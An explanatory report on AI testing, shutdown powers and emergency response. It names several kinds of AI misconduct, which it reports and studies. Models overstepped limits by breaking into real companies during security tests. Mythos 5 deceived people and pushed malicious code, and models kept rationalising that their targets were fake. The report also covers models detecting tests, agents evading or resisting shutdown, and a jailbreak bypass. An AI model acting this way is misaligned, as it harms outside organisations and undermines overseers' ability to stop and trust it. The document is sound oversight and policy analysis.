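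Aircraft engineers can supplement testing with other evidence, such as a careful review of the program's design, although Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify these extreme claims. AI developers have less evidence to add because they can't review a model's parameters in the same way.

Perennial suspension would need even lower failure rates. Suppose people use one system a million times a day for 50 years, or about 18 billion times, and society accepts a 1% total risk that at least one use causes loss of control. The risk per use would have to stay below about 1 in 1.8 trillion. Testers would need roughly 5.5 trillion tests without a failure to support that claim.

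Researchers can sometimes do better than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each question, even when it gave a harmless one. In any large set, a few questions are much more likely than the rest to draw a harmful answer. The highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the researchers could extend the trend to predict failures at up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. This helps with rare failures of a familiar kind, but it assumes that future questions will come from the same mixture as the test questions.

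The 3/n bound also depends on that assumption. Suppose the tests faithfully represent 99% of a model's uses, and the other 1% is untested. At a million uses a day, 10,000 fall in the untested part. If the model fails in one in ten of those, it will fail 1,000 times a day, and no number of clean tests on the other 99% would have revealed this.

Two figures from 2026 suggest how much the setting matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July. In ten, or about one in 12, a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

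The two reviews counted different things and covered different models, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But nobody could have predicted the second rate from the first. At a rate of one in 23,500, a tester who ran 10,000 tests would have had a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

AISI's runs were not independent either. One agent posted public messages inviting other agents to work with it, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. When runs can influence one another, a hundred may provide little more information than a few.

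### How tests differ from use

Testers have to draw out a model's worst behaviour before they can measure it, which is called elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model passes. This happened with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic audited before its limited release in June. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic admits that the audit gave no warning of the serious misbehaviour that later came to light. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real.

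Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are not forecasts for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and they acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that at least part of the situation was fake. Still, few people would call the test exotic, and Mythos 5 had already been through its audit.

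Tests can also be too coarse to separate a safer model from a less safe one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

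Time is another constraint. Irregular says its clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Irregular says the trouble usually started late, often hundreds of steps in. A company can run many copies of a test at once, but this doesn't shorten each run. A 34-hour run takes up about half of a 72-hour deadline, leaving little time to read the results, notice something odd and design a better test.

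Even a thorough test covers only the system as it was when tested. If the power company later gives its maintenance agent a web search tool, the agent can read instructions written by strangers, and nobody has tested how it responds to them.

Further training can change a model just as much. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put the variant and its released models through a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models attacked, but the variant did in 38% of runs. Anthropic trained the variant to learn what flawed training does, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can modify such models with little oversight, so the developer's test results may not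 describe the version in use.

Some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's announcement as carried by AAP.

### When a test causes harm

In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during companies' safety tests. All the incidents in the table below came from environments that Irregular had built for developers. In most of the incidents, the model was doing a common hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers.

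Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. Meta confirmed one on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed three on 18 September, all of which had happened in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its targets were real |
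|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems | Hardly considered the possibility, but tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database of live records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
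| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Google's Gemini | Entered protected systems at three companies | Stopped, according to Google |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Exploited a security flaw at one company | Meta promised a full account later |

On the Playbook's scale, these incidents were deviations, far below its threshold for loss of control. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's view that its incidents caused no damage. But the tests put outsiders at risk without their consent, and the first two companies Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

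The immediate cause was human error. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. In one, Irregular had also invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain. Irregular traces the incidents to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the matching name can't explain them all. All of the incidents did depend on the open connection. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and so had different expectations of how the tests would run.

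The companies disagree about how far the models were also to blame. Irregular says the incident it examined shows nothing notable about any model's behaviour, and Google doesn't regard its own cases as misalignment. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but after a longer investigation it said in September that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that let them continue. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

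The revised view is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as on what the models wrote at the time. It also casts some doubt on Google's view. Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, which is encouraging, but three cases are very few. With $n = 3$, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of carrying on is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63%. A model that carried on that often would still stop three times in a row one time in twenty. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped in the real incident, but it carried on in most of the researchers' replays of that moment.

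Anthropic's first search for past incidents missed a group of test runs with internet access, and that group contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, sent 9.2 million to a second stage of review and found nothing else as serious. It has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to records and staff for an outside investigation.

### Making tests safer

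AISI's incident happened under different conditions, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 took almost all the unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

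The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Nobody was watching the test itself. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said she was surprised that the developers had also not monitored such capable models in real time during testing.

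Anthropic paused its hacking tests and wrote new rules for itself and its outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Run tests in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and check the seal before every test.
- Make sure that the task has a solution within the rules.
- State what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule if the connection turns out to be open, while "you do not have internet access" becomes a false statement.
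- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and end the test if the model goes outside its limits.

These rules address the known causes well. In retrospective trials, Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. An existing monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's stated belief that nothing was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 also suggests adding a rule that a model trying to abandon an impossible task should have a way to do so.

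Safer tests may be less informative, though. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular says some scenarios lose their realism without it. A developer that runs every test offline will therefore learn less about what its model could do in an attacker's hands. AISI plans to keep some internet access, with much finer limits, and to require staff to justify it each time. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as someone is monitoring the tests, but the most realistic ones will still carry some risk to outsiders.

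### What testing has caught

The accidents are not a good reason to test less. A model that attacks a stranger's computer in a test would have been at least as dangerous if released untested. AISI's staff also saw for the first time that a model could deceive real people on its own initiative to complete a task. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos 5 at that point, so developers had time to respond before they released more capable models widely.

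Tests have also changed what companies do, as with the delay to Astra. In February 2026 Anthropic found signs that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was learning to fool its training process, and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Government evaluators at NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to attacks that hijack an AI agent, for example to send fraudulent emails.

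Once testers know about a failure, they can look for it in later models. In simulated tasks that a model could not complete without trying to cross a boundary, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. This is evidence of progress, but only on failures that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard pre-release tests. If it also trains its models on similar tasks, good scores will gradually become weaker evidence of how the models behave in situations that nobody has tested.

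The Playbook recommends designing tests around the threats in a particular deployment context, and the statistics support this. A general-purpose chatbot might receive almost any request, but the power company's maintenance agent receives about 400 a day of a few familiar kinds, so the company can replay old requests and compare the agent's rankings with its engineers' decisions. If the agent correctly handles all 12,000 requests from thirty days of records, the bound on its error rate is 3 in 12,000, or 1 in 4,000, which is at most about one error every ten days.

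The company would also have to choose its records carefully. Thirty calm days would not show how the agent handles storms, when faults arrive in clusters and mistakes matter most. The company could add records of every storm from the past five years, along with deliberately difficult cases, such as a customer reporting a sparking cable as a broken streetlight. And it would have to test the agent with the same connections and permissions it will have once deployed.

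Testing after release tightens the bound. If staff check every decision for a year and find no errors, the agent has handled 146,000 requests, and the bound falls to about one error every four months. But this works only if the agent stays the same. If its supplier updates the model every week, each version handles only 2,800 requests, and the bound for that version is about one error every two or three days. To rely on results from earlier versions, the company would have to assume that the new version behaves like the old one, which is what it needs to test. A society that wants to keep loss of control in suspension therefore has a reason to update systems in sensitive settings less often, apart from the risk of each update.

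Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of a clean record. If its developer makes cosmetic changes and repeats the test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean record is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. An evaluator who sees only the successful attempt would be misled, so developers should have to report every attempt.

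### What government evaluators can demand

Outsiders have good reason to want their own access to models. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that detecting dangerous models relied on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that most were reasonably well supplied with institutions but weaker at evaluating models and verifying companies' claims about them.

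The European Commission has had the strongest legal powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough to establish it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code where necessary, and appoint independent experts to test it.

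The Commission can test a model without relying on the developer's goodwill, but companies don't need its approval before each release. The Act also excludes most research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. A company might use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission had a clear right to examine it.

In the United States, government testing before release still depends mainly on developers' agreement. CAISI examines the models that developers choose to share, so a company could withhold the one that most needs testing. In June Anthropic promised early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and offered technical staff to help the evaluators. It also said that such rules should become law and apply equally to every leading developer.

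Some American legislators want to regulate the tests themselves. After Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, requirements to contain models under test, and a duty to disclose what goes wrong. The letter calls misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and warns that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure in the same way. Such standards would make tests safer and easier to compare, but legislators would still have to specify in law who may stop a release when a model fails.

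## Who can stop a system in use

A model can pass its tests and still turn out to be dangerous once millions of people are using it. Someone then has to withdraw it, or at least stop it from acting. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. These controls normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers.

### The June 2026 suspension

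At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive, effective immediately, to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

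The administration acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were few, minor and already known, and that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to harm. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings this narrow, no leading developer could release a new one.

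The concern came from the Amazon researchers' report, which Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing with them and the government. The company found that every other model it tried could reproduce Fable 5's attack code, and that three less capable models could identify the same flaws.

These results make the reported bypass look harmless, but they don't settle whether the government was right to act. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. An official who learned of a bypass three days after release, and didn't yet know how far it went, could reasonably have worried. But the government has never published the directive or stated its legal basis, as Perez points out, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's account.

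On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique. The classifier meant more false alarms for programmers, although Anthropic said the gap it closed had given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

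The order also disrupted companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a company's software might call a suspended model without anyone choosing it, for example if the software automatically switched to the newest version. The company could have started using Fable 5 on Tuesday without noticing and lost it on Friday evening.

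This suspension applied to the systems themselves and was meant to prevent misuse. The directive would have let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models, although a misaligned model is just as dangerous when its users are American. The episode does show that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours if the model runs on servers the developer controls or can cut off.

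### Requests and orders

The government also persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns. The *Guardian* reported the delay on 26 June and the release on 9 July, according to Perez. Officials relied on voluntary agreements that began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised to work with the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a *Politico* report cited by Bove. A request can be quicker than an order and needs no new law, but it works only if the company agrees. The company may also be under some pressure to agree. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that might switch off the company's models at will.

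Perez, a law professor, breaks the problem of stopping a system into four questions:

- What can anyone physically stop, and how quickly?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts when people disagree?

In June, only the question about physical means had a clear answer, because Anthropic could cut off access. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

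Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. The scale could give officials a clearer trigger for a suspension, although the companies drafting it make the models it would be used to judge.

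### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also measured how often harmful AI systems have been stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, set aside 80 to develop the method, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents.

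| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

People acting through institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts in 2016, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The other 32 stops came from built-in cutoffs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

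Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972, and judged that a stop was possible in every case. In 340, someone had the means and didn't use them. In the remaining 632, either the legal authority to require a stop or the technology to carry it out was missing.

| Kind of system | Missing legal authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an output for people to act on | 467 | 71 |
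| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision (agentic) | 5 | 30 |
| **All** | **506** | **126** |

American courts continued to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after its inaccuracy and racial bias became known. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had a mandate to review or withdraw it.

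For agentic systems the pattern reverses, and technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. In two of Perez's examples of missing technology, a Tesla drove under a lorry and a security robot hit a child, and neither machine could recognise the danger in time. Better sensors might have prevented both accidents, but they wouldn't help an operator shut down a software agent that had copied itself to another server. The study therefore provides little evidence about the systems that matter most for loss of control.

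### How far to trust the count

Perez did not read all 1,400 incidents alone. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each one separately from the same news reports. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

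Here $p_o$ is how often the two models agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each model used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed by chance about 63% of the time, mainly because "nothing" was the right answer so often.

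Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed beforehand, and where no rule applied, usually chose the answer less favourable to the paper's argument. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share with no stop from 80% to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correcting.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal problem, because nobody had a duty to remove it. But Perez acknowledges that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, which makes it partly a technical problem. This rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

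It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. The study therefore records no stop for the security robot, although the shopping centre took its robots out of service within days. But the study does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

A database of harms also leaves out most cases in which someone stopped a system in time. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before anyone is hurt, nobody is likely to report it. The 80% figure therefore covers only harms that reached the news and does not measure the chance of stopping any dangerous system. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are overrepresented compared with failures that are harder to notice. Still, when a harmful system did stop, it was usually because an institution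 stepped in, and the June suspension fits that pattern.

### Six places to stop an agent

A chatbot stops when its developer stops answering requests. An agent is harder to stop because its parts often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
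| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The agent's program, with actions already under way |
| The chips | The chipmaker or a regulator | Existing chips, because export controls cover buying them, not running them |
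| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, while the records needed to investigate may be lost |

Suppose the power company's maintenance agent starts sending crews to the wrong places. If the developer switches off the model, the agent makes no new bookings, but the crews still have the bookings it already made. If the company cuts the agent's access to the calendar, the agent may try to reach the crews by email. To stop the harm, the company has to cut the agent's access to both the calendar and email, find every booking the agent made and call the crews back. Perez found no law in force that covers stopping an agent at several of these points at once.

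An agent may also resist. For almost any goal, an agent achieves more by continuing to run, so avoiding shutdown can be useful to it whatever its developers built it to do. Punishing disobedience doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent loses $P$ points for ignoring a stop command and expects to gain $R$ points by carrying on. It ignores the command whenever

$$R > P$$

and for any finite penalty, some task could be worth more. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. Designers would instead have to rank obeying a stop above every other objective. Training may also teach the wrong lesson, since some systems can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them.

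Resistance was rare in the incidents that Perez studied, occurring in only two. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system trying to protect itself. However, developers have since seen more capable agents evade controls in tests, so the small number of cases is only weakly reassuring.

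Perez concludes that the power to stop an agent should lie outside the agent, and that the agent should not be able to judge whether a stop command is valid or disable the mechanism that enforces it. The mechanism also has to check who is giving the command, because an agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage.

Some researchers propose chips that keep running only if a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. The chips would stop if the renewal didn't arrive, so nobody would have to get a stop command through to a hostile system. Victorian railways used a similar principle. When a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosives to the rail, and the next driver had to stop on hearing one explode. If no further signal followed, an 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the silence as a danger signal.

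If chips need weekly renewals to keep running, a rogue system could still run for up to a week after the authorities decided to stop it. Shorter periods would reduce that delay, but a fault in the renewal system could then shut down safe AI systems too. Requiring renewals also doesn't settle who decides on each one, or on what evidence.

### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. They come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California. Only three of the seven apply to a system that is already running. California's, for example, requires a developer to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours if the company alters the licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

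Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies prepare for such a shutdown, so a company could receive a binding request to use a function it never built. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers there must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can order a suspension themselves.

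The EU's AI Act divides the job between several parties:

- **Article 14** requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to build it, and the people whom the user assigns to oversee the system may press it. No public authority may.
- **Article 26** requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend its use, and to report it, if there is reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.
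- **Article 93** allows the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Refusal can cost the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are substantial but leave gaps. An organisation that uses a system may be the first to see it misbehave, but can't inspect the model and can suspend only its own use. National authorities can order a recall, but may give the company up to 15 working days to act, which is far too long if an agent is attacking other computers. The Act also doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

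OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to test how far the Act reaches. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating both after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open as early as December. These could lead to fines, but they would come months after the agents stopped.

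### The American gap

The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI system. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. It also assigns security tasks to several officials without putting anyone in charge. None of them ordered the June suspension, which came from the Commerce Department. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but neither state gives officials who receive the reports the power to interrupt the model.

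On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to fill this gap. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off.

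The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

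The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On a strict reading, a new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the department couldn't have stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. Much would depend on whether regulators treated each new model as a separate system.

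The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that built support for it. Congress could close this gap by covering any system that acts outside its test environment, even if it is unreleased.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and will have more influence from January as a House Democratic leader. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

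### From halt to return

Aviation has a much more developed way of stopping a dangerous product. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash. China acted first, on 11 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

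The FAA imposed the ban before investigators had established the cause, which they later traced to flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, after about 20 months, but each aircraft could fly again only once its operator had made the required changes. The table compares this ban with the June suspension, using Perez's account of both.

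| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Two fatal crashes | A report of a narrow bypass |
| **Halt** | A published order under aviation law | An unpublished export-control directive |
| **Fix** | New software and pilot training | A new classifier |
| **Check** | Regulators reviewed and recertified the aircraft | Government researchers tested the new safeguards |
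| **Return** | Each aircraft, once it met published conditions | In stages, without published conditions |

Anthropic and the government went through similar steps, but they had to improvise them. Airlines knew what they had to do to get their aircraft flying again, while Anthropic had to work out with officials what would satisfy the government. Another company facing the same order could be given different requirements.

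Regulators can sometimes make a product safer without taking it out of use. In December 2023 the American road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas because of a problem with their automated steering. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and none had to leave the road. Similarly, officials could sometimes order an extra safeguard while a model stays in use. The government couldn't have done this immediately in June, because Anthropic hadn't yet built the classifier, but it could have restricted Fable 5's coding features and left the rest available.

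### What a stop can cost

The US government's 2010 ban on deepwater drilling shows what can happen if officials stop too much. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order, objecting that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the original decision had covered only the first order.

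Perez cites an estimate that after the drilling ban, the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Some rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill itself, rather than the ban, probably caused part of this damage.

The court's reasoning would only partly apply to AI. Two oil rigs may differ in design, crew and maintenance, but every copy of an AI model has the same parameters, so a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them. This makes it easier to justify stopping all copies of a model that has failed. Banning every company's advanced models because one had failed would be much closer to the drilling ban.

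An official has to weigh these costs against a disaster that may never happen. Suppose a stop costs $C$ and would prevent a disaster costing $H$, which has a probability $p$ of happening if nobody acts. On average, the stop is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If withdrawing a model costs its users $50 million a day, a 19-day suspension costs $950 million. Suspending the model to prevent a $100 billion disaster would be worthwhile if the probability of that disaster were above about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why waiting for proof would be a mistake when the possible harm is very large. Stopping too readily is also costly. If the probability were 0.1%, an official would impose $950 million in costs to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

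A badly planned stop can cause a disaster. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. Following railway instructions, firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, which stopped the engine that supplied the air brakes. Air slowly leaked out, the hand brakes couldn't hold the train alone, and it rolled downhill and derailed in the town. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

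An AI system that balances a power grid could pose a similar danger. If someone switched it off without warning, engineers who hadn't balanced the grid by hand for years might not manage it in time. Halting the system in a safe state would mean first handing control to the engineers in a fixed order and checking that they could cope. The AI Act requires a safe state but doesn't define one. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act calls for the Department of Homeland Security to consider this risk too.

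Perez proposes that governments require whoever controls a point where an agent can be stopped to maintain the means to stop it. In an emergency, an agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a particular activity, with as little disruption to other users as possible. Each order would give reasons, state what had to happen before the system could return, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. The companies affected could ask for a quick review.

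Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company could petition for reconsideration of a shutdown order within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's parameters and operating records so that investigators could find out what went wrong. But it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one, so a company could fix the fault and still not know when it could switch its system back on.

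## Emergency response when a system is out of control

If prevention fails, people need a plan for regaining control. Gruetzemacher bases most of the stages of such a plan on those that security teams already use to respond to cyberattacks. Somani and colleagues also treat escalation as a separate stage.

| Stage | Who acts | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Developers and operators, and sometimes victims | That a system is acting outside its limits |
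| **Verification** | Security teams and outside investigators | What is happening, whose system it is and whether it is an accident |
| **Escalation** | On-call staff, then executives, then governments | Whether the danger justifies a costly stop |
| **Containment** | The developer, then cloud and network companies | What the system needs in order to keep running |
| **Removing the threat** | Security specialists | Where every copy is |
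| **Recovery** | Whoever runs the damaged systems | That it is safe to reconnect them |

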